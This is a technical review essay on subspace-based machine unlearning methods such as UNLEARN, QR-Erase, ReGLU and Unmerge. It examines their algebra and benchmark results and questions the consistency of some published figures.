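Both of these 2026 papers report that UNLEARN reached a forget quality of 0.257 and a model utility of 0.6047 on TOFU with Llama 3, but they differ on how the task matrix was made. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports the same result and refers to "task-induced updates", which sounds more like fine-tuning.

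Starting from new random weights would be a serious problem, because subtracting the trained network's weights from the pretrained model's could change the wrong units. Swapping two internal units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. The newly trained network might use unit 7 for something that the pretrained model does in unit 300.

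This matters in practice when task vectors are moved between models. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that task arithmetic usually assumes a shared starting point. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) reports that ordinary task arithmetic fails between models with different pretraining, and that rotating the task vector into the second model's coordinates substantially improves the results. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reports that averages of two image models' weights had a lower loss after the units of one model were reordered to match the other. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) extends such transfers to models with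 layers of different widths. Lizzo and Heck describe no alignment step.

If training starts from the pretrained weights, the task vector should align with the inputs that each layer of the pretrained model receives on the task. Each gradient step changes a layer's weights by an error signal multiplied by that layer's inputs, so *Unmerge* argues that a task vector lies almost entirely in the span of the layer's inputs during training. These are close to the pretrained model's inputs if training starts from that model, but they are the activations of a random network if it starts from random weights. The argument is somewhat weaker for LoRA, which initializes one of its two thin matrices randomly, so some of the input directions in the product may have little to do with the task.

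UNLEARN's results are easier to explain if training started from the pretrained weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a random vector barely affected the target tasks. Subtracting UNLEARN's matrices, however, removed the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems and left unrelated abilities nearly intact. Lizzo and Heck also added task matrices to Llama 2 7B to improve its legal reasoning, which raised its average LegalBench score from 48.0 to 67.0, compared with 66.8 for LoRA fine-tuning. Matrices trained inside a random network seem unlikely to have these effects. It would also be hard to teach such a network school mathematics by training one thin matrix at a time on a few thousand problems. Lizzo and Heck therefore probably trained T on top of the pretrained model in at least some experiments, and the pretrained model is the better starting point for reimplementing UNLEARN.

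### What subtraction removes

Even a well-aligned T is only a change made by training, and its size may not match that of what the model already knew about the task. TOFU is a more favourable case because the model learned about the invented authors during fine-tuning, so its weights contain a change that could be subtracted.

The formulas in the UNLEARN and QR-Erase papers all use subtraction, although Lizzo and Heck's survey describes UNLEARN's last step as a projection of the weights, which would be a different operation. If the model's weights have size 3 along some direction and T has size 1, subtracting T leaves 2, whereas projecting the direction out leaves zero. Subtraction can therefore remove too little or too much even when the method has found the right direction.

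### A cheaper way to find the directions

Singular value decomposition is slow for large matrices. In QR-Erase, Lizzo and Heck replace it with pivoted QR decomposition. This method scales the longest column of a matrix to length one to get the first direction. It then subtracts that direction's component from every other column, picks the longest remainder, and repeats. For the small matrix M used earlier, with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), the longest column is (4, 2). The other column is half of it, so nothing remains after the first step, and the procedure correctly finds one direction.

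The decomposition of the unwanted task's matrix is

TΠ = QR

where Π reorders the columns, Q contains the orthogonal directions and R contains the coefficients needed to rebuild the columns. If Qᵣ contains the directions of the retained task, the rest of the method is

P = QᵣQᵣᵀ

T′ = (I − P)QRΠᵀ

W′ = W − T′

I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by I − P removes the part that lies in the retained subspace. Since QRΠᵀ equals T, the second line simplifies to T′ = (I − P)T.

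This simplification explains much of why QR-Erase and UNLEARN give similar results. If both methods keep every direction of the two task matrices and UNLEARN projects output directions, they subtract the same matrix. The choice of decomposition matters only if they discard some directions. Lizzo and Heck conclude that an optimal decomposition is unnecessary because QR-Erase stayed within 5% of the original method in their experiments. If the task matrices already have low rank, we should expect close results from the algebra alone.

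The formula also shows that QR-Erase projects on the output side. An input from the retained task can still produce a different output after the edit, but the difference is orthogonal to the retained task matrix's output directions. Keeping the layer's output unchanged for chosen inputs requires a projection on the input side. The formula for UNLEARN refers to singular vectors without specifying a side.

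When QR-Erase keeps only k directions, it may not find the best ones. Lizzo and Heck cite the bound

sin Θ ≤ σₖ₊₁ ‖R₁₁⁻¹‖

where σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value left out and R₁₁ is the top-left k-by-k block of R. Θ should be the largest angle between the recovered subspace and the span of the k leading output singular vectors. Lizzo and Heck instead compare the recovered subspace with all of T's output directions, but it always lies inside that larger space, so the comparison isn't informative.

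If R₁₁ captures the leading directions well, the bound is about σₖ₊₁/σₖ, so it is useful only when there is a spectral gap, meaning σₖ₊₁ is much smaller than σₖ. If σₖ₊₁ is 1 and σₖ is 10, the angle is at most about 6 degrees, but if they are 9 and 10, it could be as large as 64 degrees. A more careful algorithm, strong rank-revealing QR, guarantees that R₁₁ is reasonably good. QR-Erase uses standard pivoted QR, which usually works well but can fail on specially constructed matrices.

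Lizzo and Heck's speech experiments suggest that a large gap may not be necessary. Forgetting stopped improving at rank 8 with singular value decomposition and at rank 10 with pivoted QR, although higher ranks still reconstructed the task matrix more accurately. If the gap had been sharp, the reconstruction error would have levelled off too.

Lizzo and Heck found that pivoted QR reduced decomposition time by 65–68%, from 2,177 seconds to 742 for an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix. They measured this on random matrices with an old two-core laptop processor and did not include the time needed to train the task matrices. Since T is already a product of two thin matrices, one can also compute its singular value decomposition from those without decomposing the full matrix. At rank 4, that takes on the order of a million arithmetic operations instead of hundreds of billions. Pivoted QR therefore saves time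 on a large matrix of unknown structure, but the saving probably matters little for UNLEARN.

### Choosing which layers to edit

UNLEARN edits every layer for which it has trained a task matrix. In QR-Erase, Lizzo and Heck also tested a version that edits only the layers where the task matrix is large. They define a layer's energy as

E = ‖T‖ / (sum of ‖T‖ over all candidate layers)

where ‖T‖ is the square root of the sum of T's squared entries. They edit a layer if its energy is at least 1 divided by the number of layers, which is the average. For example, if four layers have task matrices of size 1, 2, 3 and 6, their energies are about 0.08, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.5. The threshold is 0.25, so only the last two layers change.

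The rule takes little computation, because the task matrices already exist, and it needs no extra setting. But energy measures how much training changed a layer, and the layers that changed most aren't necessarily where the model stores the knowledge. Energy also ignores overlap with the retained task. If nearly all of a layer's task matrix lies in directions shared with the retained task, the layer can have high energy even though discrimination leaves little to subtract. Measuring the size of T′ instead of T would account for this overlap.

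Lizzo and Heck found that editing fewer layers made the model forget more. When they used QR-Erase to remove arithmetic from Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% with edits in every layer, but to 20.3% with edits only in the high-energy layers. This is surprising because the high-energy layers should receive the same edits in both cases. The smaller edits may have partly cancelled the larger ones, or the two runs may have differed in some way besides the choice of layers. Adding the low-energy layers back one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

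## Does subtracting a task subspace forget more and damage less?

In Lizzo and Heck's experiments, subtracting a task subspace removed about as much of an unwanted ability as older methods did, and usually damaged a closely related ability much less. The exception was arithmetic, which their first method couldn't remove cleanly. Some of their published numbers conflict, and others match so closely that they probably don't come from separate experiments.

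### Pairs of related tasks

Lizzo and Heck first tested UNLEARN on Llama 2 70B with seven benchmarks, including two closely related pairs: GSM8K and "arithmetic" (simple calculations); and NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts) and NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into Google). They removed one task at a time and compared UNLEARN with gradient ascent, Knowledge Unlearning (KU) and Knowledge Gap Alignment (KGA), which is meant to make the model treat the forget set like data it wasn't trained on.

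| Method | GSM8K (target) | Arithmetic | NarrativeQA (target) | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.991 | 0.778 | 0.680 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.052 | 0.574 | 0.094 | 0.415 |
| KGA | 0.136 | 0.682 | 0.183 | 0.229 |
| KU | 0.043 | 0.487 | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| UNLEARN without discrimination | 0.017 | 0.633 | 0.118 | 0.263 |
| UNLEARN | 0.087 | 0.956 | 0.135 | 0.628 |

When the target was GSM8K, UNLEARN lowered the GSM8K score by 82% and the arithmetic score by only 3.5%. Gradient ascent lowered the GSM8K score by 89%, but it also lowered the arithmetic score by 42%. The results were similar when the target was NaturalQuestions. UNLEARN lowered the NaturalQuestions score to 0.147 and left NarrativeQA at 0.703, while gradient ascent left NarrativeQA at 0.483. The methods hardly differed on unrelated benchmarks. When the target was GSM8K, none of the methods lowered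 any unrelated score by more than 0.03.

The advantage comes from discrimination rather than from subtraction itself. Without discrimination, removing NarrativeQA damaged NaturalQuestions more than gradient ascent did. In the 2025 version of the paper, Lizzo and Heck varied α, which sets how much of the shared part UNLEARN spares. With NaturalQuestions as the target, raising α from 0 to 1 improved NarrativeQA from 0.419 to 0.703, while NaturalQuestions stayed between 0.141 and 0.147. Sparing the shared directions therefore barely reduced forgetting, which is the clearest evidence in these papers that two related tasks can have separate directions. UNLEARN also needed few directions, since even rank-one task matrices lowered NarrativeQA to 0.167 and left NaturalQuestions at 0.599.

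The comparison with other methods is less convincing. UNLEARN's discrimination step used arithmetic examples to protect arithmetic, but the baselines apparently had no such examples, since Lizzo and Heck don't describe giving them any. A fairer test would include these examples in the retain set for gradient difference, or project the forget gradient against them, but the comparison includes neither method. Two of the three baselines may also be nearly the same method, since Lizzo and Heck later cite the same work by Jang and colleagues for both gradient ascent and KU.

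### The trouble with arithmetic

When arithmetic was the target, full discrimination lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.991 to 0.825, and GSM8K stayed at 0.461. Lowering α removed more of both abilities. At α = 0.25, Lizzo and Heck report 0.229 for arithmetic and 0.214 for GSM8K. Gradient ascent, the simplest baseline, forgot more arithmetic with almost the same collateral damage, scoring 0.084 on arithmetic and 0.215 on GSM8K.

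Perhaps no method should be able to remove arithmetic and keep GSM8K, since word problems require calculation.

Lizzo and Heck's QR-Erase paper, however, reports almost exactly this kind of separation. Editing only the high-energy layers of Llama 3 70B, where the task matrices are largest, lowered the arithmetic score from 0.995 to 0.203. The score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell only from 0.505 to 0.481, and the MMLU score only from 0.796 to 0.791.

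It is hard to believe from these results that the edit removed the model's ability to do arithmetic. Most competition problems involve some calculation, and a model that gets four out of five simple calculations wrong should struggle with them. The edit may instead have disrupted how the model answers the arithmetic benchmark's short questions, while leaving its ability to calculate mostly intact. Asking for the same calculations in different words, or checking the calculations in the model's MATH solutions, would help distinguish these explanations.

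Accuracy alone can't show that a model has lost knowledge, because it doesn't show why an answer was wrong. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example from WMDP in which unlearned models gave malformed answers to an open-ended version of a question, which their multiple-choice results didn't reveal. Lizzo and Heck now distinguish between behavioral forgetting, which a benchmark can measure, and information being inaccessible, which they argue testing can't certify. Their task-removal results are evidence of behavioral forgetting on the chosen benchmarks, but they don't show that the underlying knowledge has left the weights.

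### Forgetting invented authors

On TOFU, Lizzo and Heck made Llama 3 forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. One of their baselines was FLAT, a 2024 method that adjusts the training loss and uses only the forget set.

| Method | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.623 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.029 |
| FLAT | 0.610 | 0.084 |
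| UNLEARN | 0.605 | 0.257 |
| QR-Erase | 0.594 | 0.243 |
| QR-Erase, high-energy layers | 0.612 | 0.279 |

UNLEARN and both versions of QR-Erase pass Lizzo and Heck's threshold of 0.1 with little loss of utility. Their lead over FLAT depends on that threshold, because FLAT passes too under Maini and colleagues' original threshold of 0.05. FLAT's utility is also slightly higher than UNLEARN's. The difference between 0.243 and 0.279 means little, because both values pass.

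NPO may have been at a disadvantage because Lizzo and Heck list no retain loss among their settings for it, while Zhang and colleagues used one in their successful runs with 20 authors. The models also differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but NPO can probably reach a utility above 0.23.

Gradient difference is missing from the table because Lizzo and Heck report two different utilities for it. The utility is 0 in the main text of their August 2026 QR-Erase paper, which they describe as catastrophic degradation, but 0.587 in the appendix, in their January 2026 paper and in their October one. The forget quality is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ in all of them, so the zero is probably a copying mistake. Gradient difference fails the test either way, but if 0.587 is correct, the model kept most of its general ability and failed only because its answers about the forgotten authors didn't resemble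 those of a model that had never seen them.

Lizzo and Heck also report that UNLEARN passed on two other models, Mixtral and Aya 23. For Mixtral, the January paper gives a forget quality of 0.334 in one place and 0.215 in another, while the QR-Erase paper gives 0.234. All three are above 0.1, so UNLEARN passes with any of them. The January paper also describes forget quality as a comparison with the *original* model, which would make a high score a sign of failure. This must be a mistake, because the original model would then score 1, and its score is close to zero.

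### Forgetting speakers and recordings

Lizzo and Heck also tested both methods on speech, using the speech model HuBERT and Qwen3-Omni, which handles text as well as audio. They fine-tuned each model to identify speakers in VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrities' voices. They measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right speaker is among the model's five best guesses.

One experiment removed every recording of certain speakers. Low accuracy on those speakers is the right goal, because a model retrained without their recordings could not learn their names. On Qwen3-Omni, UNLEARN lowered accuracy on the forgotten speakers from 87.1% to 19.5%, while accuracy on the retained speakers fell from 87.4% to 81.5%. QR-Erase with only high-energy layers did slightly better, at 16.4% and 83.3%. Gradient ascent left 26.1% accuracy on the retained speakers. SCRUB, which alternates between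 forgetting and retention steps, left 51.7% accuracy on the forgotten speakers and 48.4% on the retained ones.

The other experiment removed randomly chosen recordings. A model retrained without them would still have other recordings of most of the same people, so it should recognise their voices in the removed recordings about as well as in new ones. Low accuracy on the removed recordings is therefore the wrong goal. Before unlearning, Qwen3-Omni scored 94.4% on the recordings to be forgotten and 94.1% on a third set, apparently of test recordings. This suggests it had hardly memorised individual recordings, and retraining would leave accuracy at around 94%.

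QR-Erase instead lowered it to 52.5%, and to 15.7% with edits only in the high-energy layers. The second figure is further from the retraining target, although Lizzo and Heck present it as a large improvement. Someone who knew the speakers could also use the model's unusual failures to work out which recordings had been removed.

The result is also hard to explain in terms of subspaces. Randomly chosen recordings should produce nearly the same task directions as the rest of the collection, so discrimination should leave little to subtract. Yet accuracy on the retained recordings was still 86.3% with the high-energy edits. If this holds up, the method must be isolating something specific to the removed recordings, which Lizzo and Heck don't identify.

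### Do the numbers come from separate experiments?

The UNLEARN paper reports results for Llama 2 70B, and the QR-Erase paper reports them for Llama 3 70B. But when arithmetic is the target, both papers report the same arithmetic scores for all three baselines: 0.084 for gradient ascent, 0.017 for KGA and 0.063 for KU.

The match extends to the other benchmarks once we adjust for the models' different starting scores. Llama 3 scored 0.796 on MMLU and Llama 2 scored 0.583, a ratio of 1.365. Multiplying gradient ascent's old MMLU score of 0.577 by this ratio gives 0.788, exactly its new score. The same calculation turns the old GSM8K scores into the new MATH scores, even though the benchmarks differ. For KU, for example, 0.183 × 0.505/0.483 gives 0.191, which is its new MATH score.

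This calculation reproduces, to three decimal places, 11 of the 12 new scores for the three baselines and UNLEARN on all three benchmarks. The exception is KGA on MMLU, where the calculation gives 0.793 and Lizzo and Heck report 0.773.

Separate experiments would almost never agree so closely. The most likely explanation is that Lizzo and Heck rescaled the old results instead of running these methods on Llama 3. They describe the baselines as those "reported in the original benchmark", so they may have meant only to make old results comparable with new ones. But they don't mention rescaling, and the table presents the scores as if they came from the same model. The scores for these four methods shouldn't count as a second confirmation of the 2024 results.

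The speech experiments contain another suspicious pattern. In the experiment with random recordings, HuBERT's three scores before unlearning were 84.1%, 84.4% and 83.7%. Qwen3-Omni's were each exactly 10 points higher, at 94.1%, 94.4% and 93.7%. In the experiment with whole speakers, Qwen3-Omni's scores were each exactly 14 points higher. Two very different models are unlikely to produce these differences by chance. Forgetting and damage are both measured from the scores before unlearning, so the speech results for at least one of the models are uncertain until Lizzo and Heck explain the pattern.

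### Why would editing fewer layers remove more?

Restricting QR-Erase to high-energy layers greatly increased forgetting of arithmetic and random recordings, but made little difference for whole speakers or TOFU. Arithmetic and random recordings are the two cases where the forget and retain tasks should be hardest to separate, yet choosing layers doesn't change how QR-Erase separates the tasks within a layer.

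UNLEARN scores 0.828 with every layer edited and 0.201 with high-energy layers edited, but this difference may partly be an artefact. The 0.828 is one of the scores that match a rescaled Llama 2 result, so the two scores may come from different models. QR-Erase's score with every layer edited, 0.813, has no counterpart in the earlier papers, so it needs another explanation.

One possibility is that edits in different layers interfere with each other, since each layer works on the output of the one before. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained models to produce less toxic text by changing several layers at once. Changing more layers usually increased forgetting, but the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. *Subspace Control* (2026) similarly reports that using more directions doesn't always increase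 forgetting. On WMDP, forgetting was strongest with 128 directions and weakened above 256. General ability also declined above 256, whereas the extra edits in QR-Erase apparently weakened forgetting but barely affected MMLU and MATH scores.

A useful control would be to edit the same number of randomly chosen layers, but Lizzo and Heck do not report one. If random layers worked as well as high-energy ones, the benefit would come from making fewer edits, and we could not use energy to tell where the knowledge is.

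Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) ran this control with a different method in *GROM*. They calculate an edit directly from the layer's inputs on forget and retain data, without training, and apply it to a band of adjacent layers that contribute more to the forget set's answers than to the retained ones. Editing random layers instead did worse on all four benchmarks they tested, though the margin varied erratically. They also found that edits to a single layer or a narrow band removed too little, the opposite of the pattern in QR-Erase.

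*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a similar control in knowledge editing, which changes individual facts instead of removing them. On Gemma 3 12B, the chosen layers had an overall score of 0.78, compared with an average of 0.71 for three random ones. But the chosen layers scored slightly lower on leaving unrelated facts alone, at 0.77 compared with 0.80, so a good layer can make an edit more effective without making it less damaging.

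These controls show that the choice of layer matters, but they don't support choosing by energy. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) ranks layers by how strongly they respond to the forget set relative to the retain set, which, unlike energy, accounts for possible damage. The method then adds layers in that order until it meets a stopping criterion. This assumes that editing more layers increases forgetting.

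The best layer to intervene in also seems to vary. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tested six of the 26 layers in a small Gemma model and found that intervening in layer 3 removed the most cybersecurity knowledge, with smaller effects in deeper layers. GROM's scoring rule, by contrast, selects late layers. In *TULIP* (2026), choosing a layer separately for each input improved every existing method tested with it, especially in model utility. If the best layer differs between questions, no fixed set of layers for a whole task will be the best choice for every question.

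### Has anyone else tested it?

All the published results for UNLEARN and QR-Erase seem to come from Lizzo and Heck's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Lizzo and Heck promised in the 2025 paper to release their code, but neither the code nor an outside replication appears to be available. They have also applied for a patent on modifying models for specific tasks, so they may have a financial interest in the method.

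The tables in these papers don't include error bars either. Removing NarrativeQA with UNLEARN raised the score on IMDB, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, from 0.952 to 0.969. This suggests that differences of about 0.02 may be noise. The main differences on GSM8K and the question-answering tasks are far larger, so noise alone is unlikely to explain them.

The nearest outside evidence concerns simpler forms of subtraction. *Subspace Control* compares its own method, which makes many small updates, with POME, which makes a single edit based on a task vector. On WMDP, POME removed much less of Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that subtracting a task vector left memorised books almost intact. Neither experiment tested UNLEARN, and both groups were promoting their own methods, but the results are reasons to doubt that UNLEARN's success on GSM8K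 would carry over to other kinds of knowledge. An outside group could start by repeating the GSM8K experiment on an open model, giving every method the same arithmetic examples to protect and including randomly chosen layers as a control.

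## Are subspace methods really an alternative to penalties and gradient projection?

Subspace methods are only partly an alternative to penalties and gradient projection. A heavy enough penalty on the right directions gives the same result as projecting those directions out, and most recent methods combine penalties with projection. The choice between them matters less than whether a method identifies the directions that the retained abilities depend on.

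### When a penalty becomes a projection

Suppose a model has two weights, and unlearning changes them by w = (w₁, w₂). The forget loss rises fastest along f = (0.6, 0.8), so f · w measures forgetting to first order. The retain loss rises by ½w₁², which means that retained abilities depend only on the first weight. We can choose the change by minimising

−f · w + ½|w|² + (λ/2)w₁²

The first term rewards forgetting, the second keeps the change small, and the third is the retain loss with weight λ. The minimum is at w₁ = 0.6/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0.8.

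| λ | Change in weights | Forgetting | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| 9 | (0.06, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| No limit | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 |

Projecting (1, 0) out of f also gives the last row. In this simple case, a hard projection is the limit of a penalty as λ grows, so the gain comes from identifying (1, 0) as the direction to protect. The penalty (λ/2)|w|² instead applies equally in every direction. At λ = 9 it gives (0.06, 0.08), which does the same damage as the targeted penalty but produces only 0.10 of forgetting instead of 0.68.

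Elastic weight consolidation would find the right direction here, because it coincides with a single weight. Gradient projection would miss it on the first step, since the retain gradient is zero at the starting point and the direction shows up only in the curvature of the retain loss. Subspace methods instead get their directions from sources such as the layer's activations or a separately trained task matrix.

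The rank of the retained subspace plays much the same role in projection as λ does in the penalty. Suppose the retain loss has curvature 1, 0.1 and 0.01 along three directions. With λ = 9, the penalty multiplies the forget step along them by 0.10, 0.53 and 0.92. A projection multiplies it by either 0 or 1 along each direction, so whoever chooses the rank has to decide whether to protect the middle one.

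*Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. It approximates the retain loss near its minimum by a quadratic with curvature matrix H. Among all steps that produce the same first-order forgetting, the one that increases this approximate loss least is proportional to H⁻¹f, which is f with its component along each principal direction of curvature divided by the curvature in that direction.

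This step can be better than a hard projection. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and we scale every step to produce one unit of forgetting. Following f raises the retain loss by 1.04. Projecting out the first weight gives the step (0, 1.25), which raises it by 0.78. The best step is about (0.21, 1.10), which raises it by 0.68. The projection does worse because all the forgetting has to come from changing the second weight, which retained abilities also depend on.

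Minimising −f · w plus a multiple of the retain loss gives exactly this best step, so within the approximation an ordinary retain penalty would find it without anyone identifying a subspace, provided that the retain set was representative and training reached the minimum. Neither is guaranteed in practice, because retain sets are small samples and unlearning often stops after a few passes through the data. Explicit directions may help most when the retain set is small and training stops early.

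### What a null-space constraint guarantees

Some subspace methods offer a guarantee that penalties and gradient projection lack. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by W, and unlearning adds a change D to W. If Dx = 0 for every retained input x, then

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx = Wx

so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same. This is a null-space constraint, since the null space of D is the set of inputs that D sends to zero. The size of D doesn't matter, whereas the guarantee from gradient projection holds only for small steps.

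If the columns of V form an orthonormal basis for the span of the retained inputs, replacing D with D(I − VVᵀ) enforces the constraint. For any x in that span, VVᵀx equals x, so the new matrix sends x to zero. This also protects uncollected inputs that are linear combinations of the collected ones.

The guarantee also holds when several layers are edited. If the first edited layer gives its original output, the next one receives its original input, and so on through the network. The model's output on a retained text is therefore unchanged if every edited layer satisfies the constraint for every token of that text.

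A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 independent input directions, and several thousand tokens of varied text could span all of them. The constraint would then rule out any change to the layer. Methods therefore protect only the leading directions, which makes the guarantee approximate. If those directions contain 95% of an input's squared length, the unprotected remainder is still 22% as long as the input. The resulting errors also change the inputs to later layers, whose constraints were computed from the original model's activations.

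Researchers have used such constraints for both image classifiers and language models. *Unmerge* describes null-space calibration (2024), which restricts the unlearning update to the null space of retained activations. *Where, What, and How to Forget* describes KUDA (2026), which combines null-space constraints with changes to the model's internal representations and with causal tracing, a way of finding the parts of a model that affect an answer.

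### Why protecting outputs is weaker

QR-Erase has no such guarantee, because it projects on the output side. For example, with the matrix M from the introduction, which has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), protecting the input (1, 0) leaves a matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 2), which sends (1, 0) to zero. Protecting the output direction (1, 0) instead leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), which sends the input (1, 0) to (0, 1). Subtracting this second matrix therefore changes the layer's output on an input we wanted to protect.

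The change is at right angles to the protected output direction, so it may do no harm if it doesn't affect later layers. But language models regularly rescale vectors to a standard length. If an edit turns (3, 0) into (3, 4), the vector's length grows from 3 to 5, and rescaling shrinks the original component to 60% of what it would have been without the edit. UNLEARN preserved arithmetic, which suggests that directions from a related task can be useful without a null-space guarantee, but that evidence comes from particular benchmarks.

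Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, turn output-side protection into a penalty. Their method, ReGLU, trains a LoRA correction BA by minimising

forget loss + γ · retain loss + λ‖BᵀP‖²

The columns of P are the main directions of the layer's original outputs on retained text. Xiao and colleagues begin from the null-space condition that the correction should have almost no effect on retained inputs. But the last term of the loss only pushes the correction's outputs away from the directions in P, without requiring the outputs to be small.

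ReGLU's starting point comes closer to the null-space condition. Xiao and colleagues look for directions in which a layer's outputs vary a lot on forget text and little on retained text. They weight the covariance matrices of the outputs on the two kinds of text, subtract the retained matrix from the forget matrix, and use the leading eigenvectors of the difference as the columns of Q. Training starts from B = Q and A = QᵀW₀, so the correction initially outputs the part of the layer's original output that lies along Q. That part is small for retained text if the method has found good directions. Once training begins, only the ordinary retain loss helps keep A's response to retained inputs small.

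ReGLU's results on TOFU depend heavily on the forget loss. The inverted hinge loss lowers the probability of the unwanted token and raises that of its strongest competitor. With this loss and Llama 2 7B, ReGLU reached a forget quality of about 0.08 when forgetting 20 authors, assuming the published logarithms are base 10. That passes the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas the same loss without ReGLU scored about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. ReGLU also passed for two authors but failed for ten, at about 4 × 10⁻⁶. With gradient difference as the loss, it failed for 20 authors, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Xiao and colleagues considered only models that kept at least 95% of their original utility, so low utility doesn't explain the differences.

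### Giving each task its own directions

Huang and colleagues use subspaces to guide gradient projection. They study vision models in which several tasks share one LoRA correction, and they sometimes remove an image from only one task. For example, a model might have to forget an image's labelled objects but retain its depth measurements.

Huang and colleagues assign each task a subspace of the correction's small inner dimension and restrict that task's gradients to it. They penalize overlap between the subspaces of different tasks. They then project the forget gradient against up to three retain gradients, one after another. These retain gradients come from other images on the same task, the same images on other tasks, and other images on other tasks. Each update combines the projected forget gradient with an ordinary retain gradient, each with its own step size. The ratio of the two step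 sizes balances forgetting against retention, much as λ does.

Projecting against several gradients in turn doesn't guarantee that the result is orthogonal to all of them. Suppose the retain gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the forget gradient is (0, 1). The first projection changes nothing, because (0, 1) is already orthogonal to (1, 0). The second gives (0.5, 0.5), which is no longer orthogonal to (1, 0). OrthoGrad avoids this by first finding an orthonormal basis for all the retain gradients.

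The method still did well on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks. The score measures how far a model deviates from the desired behaviour, which is to match a retrained model on what it should forget and the original model on everything else. When the model had to forget one task's labels for 10% of the images, the average deviation was 13%, compared with 25% for the best competing method in each case.

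An ablation suggests that the choice of retained examples matters more than the task subspaces. When the model had to forget some object labels, the deviation was 16% with the full method and 21% without the task subspaces. It rose to 77% when the method no longer protected object labels on other images. These labels were the retained examples most closely related to the target, so the result fits with UNLEARN, where including arithmetic examples protected arithmetic.

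### Unmerge: a penalty on shared directions

Unmerge, from September 2026, combines activation subspaces with a weighted penalty. It treats fine-tuning as having merged a part to forget and a part to retain into a single weight change, τ. For each layer, it looks for a forget component F to subtract by minimising

‖(τ − F)P_f‖² + λ‖FP_r‖² + γ‖F‖²

P_f and P_r project onto the main directions of the layer's inputs on forget and retain data, respectively. The first term penalizes the effect of the remaining change, τ − F, on forget inputs. The second penalizes the effect of F on retained inputs, so it is a null-space constraint written as a penalty. The third keeps F small.

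Unmerge restricts F to the forget directions by writing it as BQ_fᵀ, where the columns of Q_f are those directions. If the columns of Q_r are the retained directions and C = Q_fᵀQ_r measures their overlap, the exact solution is

B = τQ_f((1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ)⁻¹

For a single forget direction whose cosine with the retained subspace is c, this gives the earlier fraction 1/(1 + γ + λc²). It has the same form as 1/(1 + λ) in the two-weight example, with c² in place of the curvature.

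However, the limit at large λ is different. In the two-weight example, a large penalty ruled out the first weight, but the change could still use the second. Unmerge can't rotate a forget direction as UNLEARN does, so a very large λ suppresses any direction that overlaps even slightly with the retained subspace. With a cosine of 0.3 and λ = 1,000, only about 1% of the component along that direction remains in F.

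Unmerge subtracts αF from the weights, so besides λ and γ it needs a third setting, α, which controls the strength of the edit. The researchers chose the settings for Unmerge and the competing methods by comparing the results with a retrained model. For forgetting a whole class of images, though, they also found a way to choose α without a retrained model, which is to use the smallest value that brings accuracy on the forget set down to 1%. On one group of classes, this rule picked the best available value in five of six configurations.

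*Unmerge* tests the method mainly on image classifiers. In one experiment, ResNet-50 had to forget five related CIFAR-100 classes, such as five kinds of tree. The score compares the edited model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forgotten classes, the retained classes and new test images. It multiplies three numbers, each equal to 1 minus the accuracy gap on one of these sets, so a score of 1 means that all three accuracies match.

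For a classifier that started from pretrained weights, the best version of Unmerge averaged 0.985 over three groups of classes. Kodge and colleagues' 2024 hard projection method scored 0.962, gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.899, and subtracting an ordinary task vector scored 0.858. The gap between soft and hard protection was much larger when the classifier had to forget ten kinds of animal from TinyImageNet, where Unmerge scored 0.990 and the hard projection 0.819.

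These scores measure the model's answers and are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The paper reports that blocking the forgotten classes at the output of the unedited model matches retraining on this score too. It also reports that a simple classifier trained on the edited model's internal features could still recognise the forgotten classes, as it could for every approximate method tested.

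The most useful experiment removes terms from Unmerge's objective and retunes α each time. It also compares two ways of choosing the forget directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which forget inputs vary most. The other method trains a probe for each class to find directions that distinguish that class from retained images. The table gives scores for forgetting trees.

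| Forget directions and starting weights | First term only | With size term | With retain term | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, pretrained | 0.480 | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Class probes, pretrained | 0.809 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| PCA, from scratch | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Class probes, from scratch | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

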